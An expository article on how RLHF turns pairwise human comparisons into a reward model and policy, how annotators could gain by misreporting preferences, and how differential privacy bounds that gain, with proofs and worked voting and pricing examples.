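# Differential privacy as approximate strategyproofness when human feedback is aggregated

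## How comparisons become a reward model, and why an annotator might lie

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or tactful, because people can recognise a good response far more easily than they can define one. Developers show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the system to produce responses that score highly.

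Annotators disagree, and their answers shape a system that many other people will use. An annotator who cares how the system turns out may therefore have a reason to answer falsely. Economists study the same problem in elections and auctions. Differential privacy, which computer scientists devised to protect confidential data, is relevant to this problem because it limits how much any one person's data can change a result.

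### From comparisons to scores

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The data are a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the one they rejected. When annotators rank several responses at once, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula. With r(a) for the score of response a, it reads:

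P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 means that a wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. The choice is never certain, however large the lead, so the formula allows for mistakes and changes of mind.

Developers then look for the scores that would have made the recorded choices most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. In practice they adjust a neural network to minimise a sum with one term per comparison, log(1 + exp(−lead)), where the lead is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A comparison with a lead of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, and one with a lead of −2 adds 2.13. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer a to b, the best lead of a over b for that pair alone is log(70/30), about 0.85, because the formula then gives a 70% chance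 of choosing a.

Two different groups could have produced that 70%. All 100 people might be unsure, each choosing a 70% of the time, or 70 might be certain of a and 30 certain of b. The standard procedure pools the labels regardless of who gave them, so it gives a the same lead in both cases. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, class the annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning something that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. When annotators really disagree, fitting one score per response settles the disagreement in favour of some of them, as a vote would, even if the developers didn't intend to hold one.

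### From scores to a policy

The reward model is only a means. What users meet is the policy, the rule that maps a prompt to a response, which here is the trained language model itself. Developers start from a model π₀ that already writes sensible replies and adjust it to maximise

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π differs from the old policy π₀, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the optimisation runs to completion, the new policy produces each response with probability proportional to π₀(response) × exp(β × score).

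That exponential can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose π₀ was equally likely to give a or b, and a leads by 0.85, as above. The trained policy gives a 70% of the time at β = 1, in line with the annotators, but 98.6% of the time at β = 5. Somebody who wants to steer the system can therefore gain a lot from a small shift in the scores.

### What strategyproof means

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for collective decisions among self-interested people. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2018) defines the terms we need. Each participant has a type, which is their private information. In RLHF, an annotator's type is what they really think of the possible responses. A mechanism is a rule, possibly random, that turns everyone's reported types into an outcome. In RLHF, the mechanism is the whole pipeline from labels to trained policy, and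 the outcome is the policy. Utility is a number, between 0 and 1 in Pai and Roth's setting, for how good a participant considers the outcome. When the outcome is random, we use its average utility, which assumes that participants are risk-neutral.

A mechanism M is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is approximately strategyproof if misreporting can gain a participant at most some small amount γ. In symbols, for every participant i with true type tᵢ, every false report t′ᵢ and every set of reports t₋ᵢ from the others:

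E[uᵢ(M(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(M(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ))] − γ

Setting γ to 0 gives exact strategyproofness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) explains that researchers who train neural networks to run auctions use "regret" to mean the most a participant could gain by lying, and that they try to reduce it during training.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, rules out exact strategyproofness for nearly every desirable voting rule. If there are three or more alternatives and each can win under some set of votes, a deterministic rule is strategyproof only if a single voter dictates the winner. Randomness helps little, because a random rule is strategyproof only if it is a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two alternatives fixed in advance.

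### A lie that pays

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this theorem to show that any strategyproof form of RLHF causes a large loss of welfare. It also gives a small example of an annotator lying, with two annotators and two candidate responses. Each response has two numerical features, which we can think of as its brevity and its caution. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). An annotator's utility from a response is a weighted sum of its features. Annotator 1 has weights (1, 0) and cares only about brevity, while annotator 2 has weights (0, 1) and cares only about caution.

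The training method in the example, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each annotator's weights separately rather than pooling the labels, then selects the response with the highest total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume there is enough data to recover the reported weights exactly, so what follows does not depend on estimation error.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
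| Annotator 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total when both are truthful | 1 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total when annotator 1 lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With truthful reports, a wins and annotator 1 gets 1/2. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike caution by reporting the weights (1, −1), b wins and annotator 1 gets 3/4. Annotator 2 drops from 1/2 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. Any reported weight on caution below −1/2 is enough to make b win.

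Annotators only label pairs, so an annotator reports the weights (1, −1) by answering as a person with those weights would. By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotator 1 picks b over a about 56% of the time when honest and about 68% when lying. If two responses are equally brief, annotator 1 is equally likely to pick either when honest, but favours the less cautious one when lying. The lie only changes how often the annotator picks each response, so no single label looks unusual.

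The same false report also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the policy that is best for the worst-off annotator, so the weakness does not come from adding up utilities. If annotator 2 has the weights (1/2, 1/2), annotator 1 again moves the choice from a to b and gains 1/4.

### Pooled labels as a Borda count

Most reward models do pool their labels, which gives annotators a different opportunity to manipulate the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. In RLHF, a response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

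Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The best fit minimizes the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the score r(y) of any response y is zero. This means that the average win rate the formula predicts for y equals y's average win rate in the data, which is its Borda score. The predicted win rate always rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score, and the two rankings coincide. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

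For this result, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a score for each response that can be fitted independently of the others. A real reward model is a single network that scores every response and is trained on sparse data, so it matches Borda only approximately. Many developers also replace the labels on each pair with the majority label before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the implicit rule from Borda to Copeland. The Copeland rule, which scores each response by the number of rivals it beats in majority contests, is not strategyproof either.

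A teaching example by Shah and Micha in *Algorithmic Game Theory & Mechanism Design* shows why people might lie under the Borda count. Three voters rank four alternatives. Voters 1 and 2 both rank them b, a, c, d, and voter 3's true ranking is a, b, c, d. Alternative b wins with 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points, while a gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. If voter 3 submits a, c, d, b instead, the score of a stays at 7 but b falls to 6, so a wins.

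Voter 3 has told the truth about a against b but lied about b against c and b against d, although c and d have no chance of winning. Under a Borda count, b loses a point for every rival placed above it, however weak, so a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest competitor last. The same manipulation works on a reward model. The three rankings amount to 18 pairwise comparisons, of which voter 3 has falsified two, and a Bradley-Terry fit that meets the conditions of the theorem would now give its top score to a. Shah and Micha recall that Borda answered such complaints by saying he meant his scheme only for honest men.

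It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from voting theory and did not observe annotators acting on it. Voter 3 also knew the other votes and was one of only three voters, advantages that an annotator on a large project normally lacks. Among thousands of annotators, one person's false labels will usually move the scores only slightly. But this is not guaranteed, and the example of Kleine Buening and colleagues relies on a method in which one person's report has a substantial effect.

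### Differential privacy

If no acceptable mechanism can remove the gain from lying, a designer can still try to keep it small by limiting how much any one report can change the outcome. The standard way to state such a limit came from work on confidentiality. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, considered a trusted server that holds sensitive records and answers statistical questions about them. Exact answers can reveal personal information. Anyone who learns how many patients in a hospital have a certain disease, both before and after one patient leaves, can work out whether that patient has the disease. They proposed adding random noise to every answer, in an amount that depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record could change the true answer. The sensitivity of a patient count is 1,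 so a little noise hides any individual while the total stays useful.

An algorithm is differentially private if changing one entry in its dataset barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one entry can influence the result, and δ (delta) is a small additional allowance. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. In that case, at ε = 0.1 the factor exp(ε) is about 1.105, so changing one entry can raise a result's chance from 20% to at most 22.1%. The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the chance cannot fall below 18.1%. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72 and the 20% chance could rise to 54%, which is a much weaker guarantee.

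*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) lists two common conventions for which datasets count as neighbours. Either one entry is added or removed, or one entry is replaced with another. Replacement is the natural choice for questions about lying, because a dishonest annotator stays in the dataset and submits a different report. The designer must also decide whether an entry is a single comparison or everything one annotator contributes, which makes a very large difference for someone who labels thousands of pairs.

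The formula limits how much one entry can affect the result, and this limit is useful for more than protecting privacy. McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that participants who have only a limited effect on the outcome have only a limited incentive to lie.

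## Why differential privacy limits what a lie can gain

McSherry and Talwar made their observation while studying auctions. Suppose a company sells film downloads, which cost nothing to copy. It asks every buyer how much they would pay, then sets a single price for everyone. Buyers have a reason to understate what they would pay, since doing so could lower the price. Adding noise to the price would hide each buyer's answer, but a price that is even slightly too high can eliminate the revenue. If every buyer would pay up to $10, they would all buy at $10, but none would buy at $10.01.

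McSherry and Talwar therefore designed the exponential mechanism, a private way of choosing the price that rarely picks a bad one. They also noticed that privacy, by limiting the effect of each bid, removed most of the incentive to lie. This argument doesn't depend on prices, so it also applies to a pipeline that turns annotators' labels into a trained policy. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, credit McSherry and Talwar as the first to connect the two fields.

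### The proof

Let D be the full set of reports when one annotator is honest, and D′ the set when that annotator lies and everyone else's reports stay the same. We assume for now that everything one annotator contributes counts as a single entry, so D and D′ are neighbouring datasets. Let p(o) and p′(o) be the probabilities of outcome o under D and D′, and let u(o) be the annotator's utility from o, which lies between 0 and 1. The mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0).

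1. The annotator's expected utility from lying is the sum of u(o) × p′(o) over all outcomes.
2. Differential privacy gives p′(o) ≤ e^ε × p(o) for every outcome. Since u(o) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up: expected utility from lying ≤ e^ε × expected utility from honesty.
3. Subtracting the expected utility from honesty gives: gain from lying ≤ (e^ε − 1) × expected utility from honesty.
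4. No expected utility exceeds 1, so: gain from lying ≤ e^ε − 1.

This is McSherry and Talwar's bound. For a continuous outcome, such as the weights of a neural network, the proof is the same with integrals in place of sums. The proof doesn't depend on how D′ came about, so it covers annotators who flip particular labels as well as those who answer as a person with other tastes would. Kleine Buening and colleagues define approximate strategyproofness for the second kind of lie.

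Other versions of the bound differ only in the algebra. Pai and Roth get a bound of 2ε, because e^ε is at most 1 + 2ε when ε is at most 1. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, starts instead from the fact that expected utility from honesty is at least e^(−ε) times expected utility from lying. Since e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε, the gain from lying is at most ε.

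Roth also proves the converse, so for pure differential privacy, the limit on probabilities and the limit on incentives are equivalent. Suppose that changing one report can never multiply anyone's expected utility by more than e^ε, whatever non-negative utility function they have. If a person's utility is 1 when the outcome falls in some set S and 0 otherwise, their expected utility is the probability of S. Changing one report therefore can't multiply the probability of any set S by more than e^ε, which is the definition of differential privacy.

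Step 2 fails if utilities can be negative. Suppose a person finds two equally likely outcomes worth +1 and −1. Their expected utility is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the step would imply that they can't gain by lying, even though they might. Adding a constant to every utility so that the lowest is zero fixes this without changing how much a person gains by lying.

### A tighter bound

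At ε = 1 the original bound is 1.72, which is useless because nobody can gain more than 1. We can get a tighter bound by using the privacy guarantee twice.

For a given lie, the person who gains most is somebody with all-or-nothing tastes: utility 1 for every outcome that the lie makes more likely, and 0 for the rest. Call the first group of outcomes S, and let a be its probability when the annotator is honest and b its probability when they lie. The gain is b − a. Differential privacy limits how much the lie can raise the chance of S, and also how much it can lower the chance of everything outside S:

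b ≤ e^ε × a

1 − a ≤ e^ε × (1 − b)

Adding the two lines gives 1 + (b − a) ≤ e^ε × (1 − (b − a)), and solving for the gain gives

b − a ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

No smaller bound holds for every private mechanism. Suppose a clerk records each person's yes-or-no answer correctly with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. This satisfies ε-differential privacy. A person whose honest answer is no, but who benefits if the record reads yes, gains exactly as much by lying as the bound allows.

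When δ is not zero, the right-hand side of both lines increases by δ, and the bound becomes (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (Ghazi and Issa, 2023) gives the same bound in the form δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The bound rises by at most δ, so a value such as 0.00001 makes no practical difference. A large δ would matter, because a mechanism could satisfy the definition by letting one annotator decide everything with probability δ.

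Ghazi and Issa also calculate the corresponding limit for Laplace noise, a standard kind of random noise added to numerical answers. This limit is 1 − e^(−ε/2), somewhat below the general limit.

| ε | Original bound, e^ε − 1 | Tighter bound | Limit with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
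| 8 | 2,980 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

For small ε, the tighter bound is about ε/2. At ε = 0.1, an annotator can gain at most a twentieth of the difference between the best and the worst outcome. At ε = 3, the definition allows a lie to raise the chance of a good outcome from 5% to 95%, and at ε = 8 from 0.03% to 99.97%, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on what a lie can gain. Researchers still train language models at such values. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) uses ε = 8 for its main comparisons.

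A lie may gain little even when the guarantee is too weak to rule out a large gain. The bound has to hold even when the other reports, the lie and the annotator's preferences are all the ones that let lying gain the most. A real annotator may have none of these advantages, and a particular mechanism may never allow a gain close to the bound.

### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's mechanism suits choices where adding noise to the answer makes no sense. Nobody can add a random number to a choice between three styles of response. The designer instead lists the possible outcomes R and gives each outcome r a quality score q(D, r), which depends on the reports. The sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's report can change any outcome's score. The mechanism then picks an outcome at random, with

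probability of r proportional to exp(ε × q(D, r) / (2Δ))

Better outcomes are exponentially more likely, but none is certain. The mechanism is private because changing one report moves the score of r by at most Δ, which changes its exponential weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of r is this weight divided by the sum of the weights of all outcomes. That sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

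The randomness costs some quality, and McSherry and Talwar proved a limit on that as well. In the form that Pai and Roth give, with probability at least 1 − α the chosen outcome has a score of at least

best score − (2Δ/ε) × ln(|R|/α)

where |R| is the number of outcomes. The proof takes two steps. An outcome whose score is x below the best has a probability at most exp(−εx/(2Δ)) times that of the best outcome. There are no more than |R| such outcomes, so the chance of falling short by x or more is at most |R| × exp(−εx/(2Δ)). Setting this equal to α and solving for x gives the formula.

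The loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes and doesn't depend on the number of participants. In the auction, the mechanism comes within about (log n)/ε of the best revenue from n buyers. Roth says that the best exactly strategyproof auction known when he gave his lectures could fall short by about √n. Accepting a small incentive to lie can therefore give better results. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012) add in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* that the approach also works for some problems where exact truthfulness is impossible.

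### An example with 1,000 voters

Suppose 1,000 people rank three response styles: brief, friendly and formal. Brief and friendly each have a Borda score of 1,100, and formal has 800. One voter's true ranking is brief, friendly, formal.

If this voter ranks friendly last instead, friendly drops to 1,099 and formal rises to 801. Under the ordinary rule, brief now wins outright instead of having an even chance in a random tie-break.

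Now the exponential mechanism chooses the style, with the Borda score as its quality score. Each voter gives a style between 0 and 2 points, so the sensitivity Δ is 2. At ε = 0.1, each point multiplies a style's weight by e^0.025, or about 1.025. After the lie, friendly's weight is 0.975 times brief's, so brief's probability of winning rises from 0.500 to 0.506.

| Rule | Brief wins if the voter is honest | Brief wins if the voter lies | Largest gain the bound allows |
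|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Borda, random tie-break | 0.500 | 1.000 | none stated |
| Exponential mechanism, ε = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.05 |
| Exponential mechanism, ε = 1 | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.46 |
| Exponential mechanism, ε = 8 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.999 |

The actual gain is well below the bound in every row. An honest voter already gives "brief" the maximum of 2 points, so lying can only remove the single point they give "friendly", whereas the bound allows larger changes. At ε = 8, lying still gains the voter a lot when there is a tie.

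A tie is the best case for the liar. If brief had 1,090 points and friendly 1,110, the same lie would achieve nothing under the ordinary rule and practically nothing at ε = 8. At ε = 0.1 it would still raise brief's chances from 0.377 to 0.383. Adding randomness replaces a rare opportunity for a large gain with a small gain in any fairly close contest. It also makes the less popular style win 38% of the time here, although that style trails by only 20 points.

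For the original scores, the accuracy theorem implies that with 95% probability the winner scores at least 1,100 − (4/0.1) × ln(3/0.05), or about 936 points. The formal option scores less than that, and its exact chance of winning is about 1 in 3,600.

A smaller ε reduces the gain from lying but increases the error. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that McSherry and Talwar offer no method for choosing ε. The tradeoff between gain and error is milder with many participants. Roth suggests setting ε to 1/√n, where n is the number of participants, so that the gain and the relative error both shrink as n grows. With a million voters and three styles, ε would be 0.001 and a lie could gain at most 0.0005. With 95% probability, the winner's score would be within about 16,400 points of the best, on a scale that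 runs to two million.

The exponential mechanism closely resembles the target policy in RLHF, which gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(response) × exp(β × score). McSherry and Talwar's original version includes a starting distribution in place of π₀. If one annotator can change any score by at most Δ, a single response from the target policy satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2βΔ. With β = 5 and Δ = 0.01, ε is 0.1 without any added noise.

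Such sampling doesn't protect the whole pipeline. Zhao and colleagues point out that it makes a single sampled response private, but not the trained weights. An annotator who wants to steer the model cares about millions of future responses, and each one adds a little to their influence. Ordinary reward-model training also puts no firm limit on Δ, so the designer has to build one in.

### From a private reward model to the policy

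Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only while training the reward model. They then derive the policy from the reward model without using the comparisons again, and prove that the policy satisfies differential privacy with the same ε and δ. This follows from post-processing, the property that a calculation using only a private result, and not the data behind it, is just as private as that result.

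This also limits the gain from lying. An annotator cares about the policy, but their labels affect it only through the reward model. We can therefore define the annotator's utility for a reward model as their average utility from the policies it could produce. This utility also lies between 0 and 1, so the proof applies to it unchanged.

The result holds however strongly training favours high scores. A lie can only slightly alter the probability of each reward model. Policy training may then turn each reward model into an extreme policy, as when a lead of 0.85 became a 98.6% chance of one response with β = 5, but it can't make those probabilities depend more strongly on the lie.

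The argument fails if a later step uses the comparisons again. For example, a developer who trains ten policies and keeps the one that best matches the original labels has used those labels a second time without protection. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so any noise must be added while training the policy. Some earlier methods add noise when training both the reward model and the policy. According to Cho and Sun, these methods must divide either the data or the allowance of ε between the two stages.

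### Repeated rounds and many labels

Developers often retrain on the same comparisons, and each round gives an annotator's labels another chance to affect the result. Suppose the first round satisfies ε₁-differential privacy and the second ε₂-differential privacy. Changing one entry multiplies the probability of any first result by at most e^(ε₁) and, given that result, the probability of any second result by at most e^(ε₂). The probability of the pair is therefore multiplied by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂), even if the developer designs the second round after seeing the first result. Pai and Roth contrast this with exactly strategyproof mechanisms, which may stop being strategyproof when combined.

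Ten rounds at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 1, which raises the limit on the gain from 0.05 to 0.46. This simple sum makes the limit much higher than it needs to be. Ghazi and Issa quote an exact formula by Kairouz and colleagues for the combined effect of repeated private steps, and it gives a limit of only 0.12 for these ten rounds. The difference matters a great deal for neural networks, because even a single training run consists of many small steps that each read the data.

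If a different group of annotators labels the data for each round, each person's labels enter only one round, so the overall ε is the largest ε of any single round rather than the sum over all rounds.

A similar calculation applies when one annotator contributes many entries. Cho and Sun protect single comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label. If an annotator falsifies k of them, we can turn the honest dataset into the false one by changing one comparison at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so all k together multiply it by at most e^(kε). This is the group bound, and it limits the gain to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1).

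With ε = 0.1 per comparison, ten false labels raise the limit to 0.46. Thirty raise it to 0.91 and eighty to 0.999, so protecting single comparisons gives almost no guarantee about a person who labels thousands. The same formula applies to k people who coordinate their lies, if ε is the value per person.

The allowance δ also grows. Zhao and colleagues give the chained total as δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which they simplify to an upper limit of k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. At ε = 0.1, a δ of 0.00001 looks negligible for one comparison, but over eighty comparisons the unsimplified total is about 0.28, which is far too large.

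### No payments, and no need to know anyone's preferences

Economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms extend this idea to other collective decisions. But Nissim and colleagues note that these mechanisms only maximize the sum of everyone's valuations, and that no similar general method exists for other objectives.

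Charging annotators for moving the system towards their own preferences would be awkward in RLHF, where the developer pays them for their time. A differentially private mechanism limits the gain from lying without such charges. The developer also doesn't need to know or estimate each annotator's preferences, because the proof holds for every utility function with the stated range.

That range must be finite, as Chen and colleagues note. If the best outcome is worth W more to a person than the worst, their largest possible gain from lying is W times the figure in the table. At an ε of 0.1, this is about a twentieth of W, which is trivial for an annotator who mildly prefers shorter answers. But if the annotator secretly works for a company that would earn $1 million if the system recommended its products, the possible gain is still about $50,000.

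## A small gain from lying is not a reason to tell the truth

McSherry and Talwar took their result to mean that people might as well be honest, since lying gains them so little. Nissim and colleagues objected that this argument gives no method for choosing ε, and that differential privacy makes every report nearly optimal, including the false ones. They also pointed out that under some differentially private mechanisms, a particular lie is better than the truth whatever everyone else reports.

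### Every report is nearly optimal

The proof in the previous section compares two reports and doesn't depend on which is true, so swapping them shows that a person can gain at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) by being honest instead of lying. At ε = 0.1, an annotator who labels everything by tossing a coin gets within 0.05 of the best result they could have got. A smaller ε reduces the most a person can gain from lying and the most they can gain from honesty by the same amount.

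The theory therefore predicts very little about what people will do. Their choice will usually depend on something outside the mechanism, such as conscience, boredom, a small bribe or the wish to hide an opinion.

### When a lie is better than the truth

Nissim and colleagues illustrate their third complaint with the example of a seller of digital goods. Suppose the product is worth either $0.70 or $1.20 to each buyer, and the seller must charge everyone either $0.50 or $1. The exponential mechanism chooses the price, using total revenue as its quality score. Each buyer can then decide whether to buy, regardless of what they reported.

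Every buyer prefers the lower price. A buyer who claims a value of $0.70 instead of $1.20 reduces the apparent revenue at $1 and leaves the revenue at $0.50 unchanged, so the lower price always becomes more likely. For buyers who value the product at $1.20, lying is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other buyers do.

With ε = 0.1, each extra dollar of revenue multiplies a price's weight by e^0.05. If all 1,000 buyers value the product at $1.20 and say so, the mechanism almost certainly charges $1, earning the seller $1,000. If they all lie, it almost certainly charges $0.50, earning the seller $500. A single lie raises the chance of the lower price by at most 0.0125, so the liar gains at most about 0.6 cents. This limit holds whatever the other buyers report, but it doesn't prevent the seller from losing half the revenue when everyone lies.

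Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, calls this example "somewhat artificial", because no strategyproof mechanism could earn the best revenue there, private or not. Xiao's own example is a problem with a good strategyproof solution. A planner wants to place a facility on a street of length 1 to minimise the total distance to people's homes, and choosing the median home is exactly strategyproof. Suppose instead that the planner uses the exponential mechanism, and that one person lives at 0 and another at 2/3. If both are honest, every point between them gives the same total distance and every point beyond 2/3 is worse, so the mechanism favours the points between them. If the second person claims to live at 1, all points on the street score equally. The facility then lands between 2/3 and 1 more often, and the person's average distance falls to 5/18, which is lower than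 under honesty for every ε above zero.

In this case the randomness created an incentive to lie that the median rule doesn't have. If annotators reported how cautious they want a model to be on a scale from 0 to 1, someone with a moderate view could gain in the same way by reporting an extreme one.

Lies told for small gains can also combine to produce a bad outcome in the vote on response styles. Suppose 300 people rank brief first, friendly second and formal last, and 300 rank friendly first, brief second and formal last. The other 400 put formal first and split evenly over the rest. This gives the Borda scores used earlier: 1,100 for brief, 1,100 for friendly and 800 for formal. Now suppose each of the 600 people who like formal least ranks their favourite's main rival last instead. Formal rises to 1,400 and the other two fall to 800. At ε = 0.1, formal wins almost with certainty, although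 600 of the 1,000 voters like it least. This lie benefits those who tell it only while formal has no real chance of winning, so voters who expected others to lie would not do so themselves. But voters who each assumed that everyone else was honest could all lie and make formal win.

### A lottery that makes lying costly

Nissim and colleagues propose running a differentially private mechanism with probability 1 − q and a "commitment mechanism" with probability q. The commitment mechanism picks an outcome at random, regardless of the reports, then makes each person act as if their report were true. In the pricing example, the seller draws a random price and sells only to buyers whose reported value is at least that price. If the price is $1, a buyer who falsely claimed $0.70 goes without the product and misses a gain of 20 cents.

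A person's "reaction" is what they do after learning the outcome, such as buying a product or choosing a school. The method must be able to restrict these reactions. In the commitment mechanism, reports can't affect the outcome, so a person gains nothing by lying and may be committed to a bad reaction.

Some lies cost more than others, and each costs most under a particular outcome. Let γ be that cost for the cheapest lie, and let p be the lowest probability with which the random draw picks an outcome that exposes a given lie in this way. Honesty is strictly best if

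q × p × γ ≥ 2ε

The left side is the minimum expected loss from lying due to the commitment mechanism. The right side is the upper bound that Nissim and colleagues use for the gain from lying to the private mechanism. The tighter bound in the previous section is below ε/2, so a q one quarter as large would also work.

In the pricing example, γ is 0.2 and p is 1/2, so q must be at least 20ε. Suppose 100,000 buyers all value the product at $1.20. With ε = 0.001 and q = 2%, everyone has a reason to be honest and the seller earns 99.5 cents per buyer on average, compared with 50 cents if they all lie. With 1,000 buyers, the private mechanism needs a larger ε to pick the right price reliably, which requires a larger q. With ε = 0.012 and q = 24%, the seller earns about 92 cents per buyer.

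This answers the complaint about choosing ε, because the designer can now choose ε and q together to minimise the total error. Nissim and colleagues prove that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected result is then within

6 × √(d/(pγn)) × √(ln(npγ|S|/(2d)))

of the best. Here n is the number of people, |S| is the number of outcomes and d/n is the most that one report can change an outcome's score. If everything but n is fixed, the error shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n). The guarantee is loose. For 100,000 buyers it promises only to come within 18 cents of the best average revenue, and for ten million within about 2 cents.

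Punishment doesn't work without the private mechanism. Suppose the product is worth either 1/n or slightly more than 1 to each buyer, and the possible prices are 1/n and 1. A single high-value buyer makes 1 the better price. If the seller charges the best price and everyone else claims the low value, a high-value buyer who reports honestly raises their own price from 1/n to 1. High-value buyers therefore have a reason to keep lying, even if the seller always holds buyers to their reports. The lottery avoids this by limiting how much an honest report can move the price.

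Applying the lottery to RLHF would be difficult. With probability q, the developer would have to release a randomly chosen model, and few would agree to that. There are also so many possible policies that a uniform draw would almost never pick one that exposes a particular lie. A short list of test policies could solve this if together they exposed every lie. Letting a randomly chosen annotator dictate the policy would also reward honesty, but each annotator would be chosen with probability 1/n, so the reward would shrink as the number of annotators grew.

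The larger difficulty is that annotators usually have no reaction to restrict, because they label the data, collect their pay and may never use the model. Xiao adds that restricting reactions reveals what people reported, so the lottery as a whole isn't differentially private. For example, anyone who sees which school a family has to use learns something about the family's answers.

### Reports that bind the person who makes them

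Pai and Roth describe a simpler approach for when the designer can always hold people to their reports. The seller picks a price privately, then sells to everyone whose reported value is at least that price. A buyer's utility now depends on both the price and their own report, and for any given price the true report is best. Pai and Roth point out that this mechanism is still only approximately strategyproof, but that some false reports are now clearly worse than the truth.

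In the pricing example, honesty is strictly the best choice when reports are binding. Suppose a buyer values the product at $1.20. Let y be the probability that the price is $1 if this buyer lies, and y′ the probability if they are honest.

- Lying gives 0.70 × (1 − y), because the liar gets nothing at $1.
- Honesty gives 0.70 × (1 − y′) + 0.20 × y′, which equals 0.70 − 0.50 × y′.

Honesty is better whenever y′/y is below 1.4. Differential privacy keeps this ratio to at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 at ε = 0.1. A buyer with the lower value has no reason to overstate it, since that would make the higher price more likely and might force them to pay it. The seller can therefore use ε = 0.1 with 1,000 buyers and earn almost the full dollar from each without a lottery, but buyers can't change their minds after reporting their values.

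To make annotators' reports binding, the developer would have to give them something that depends on their own labels and suits them best when those labels are honest. A personalised model is the obvious candidate. The developer would train the shared model on everyone's labels, limiting each person's influence, and would also give each annotator an assistant tuned to their own labels.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' annotator cares only about brevity but pretends to dislike caution. Suppose the personal assistant must choose between a response with brevity 0.9 and caution 0.5 and another with brevity 0.75 and caution 0. It picks the second because of the false labels, and the annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.9. But the lie does no harm in the original choice between a and b, because the assistant would pick b either way. How much the annotator loses by lying therefore depends on how often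 their own prompts involve choices that the lie affects.

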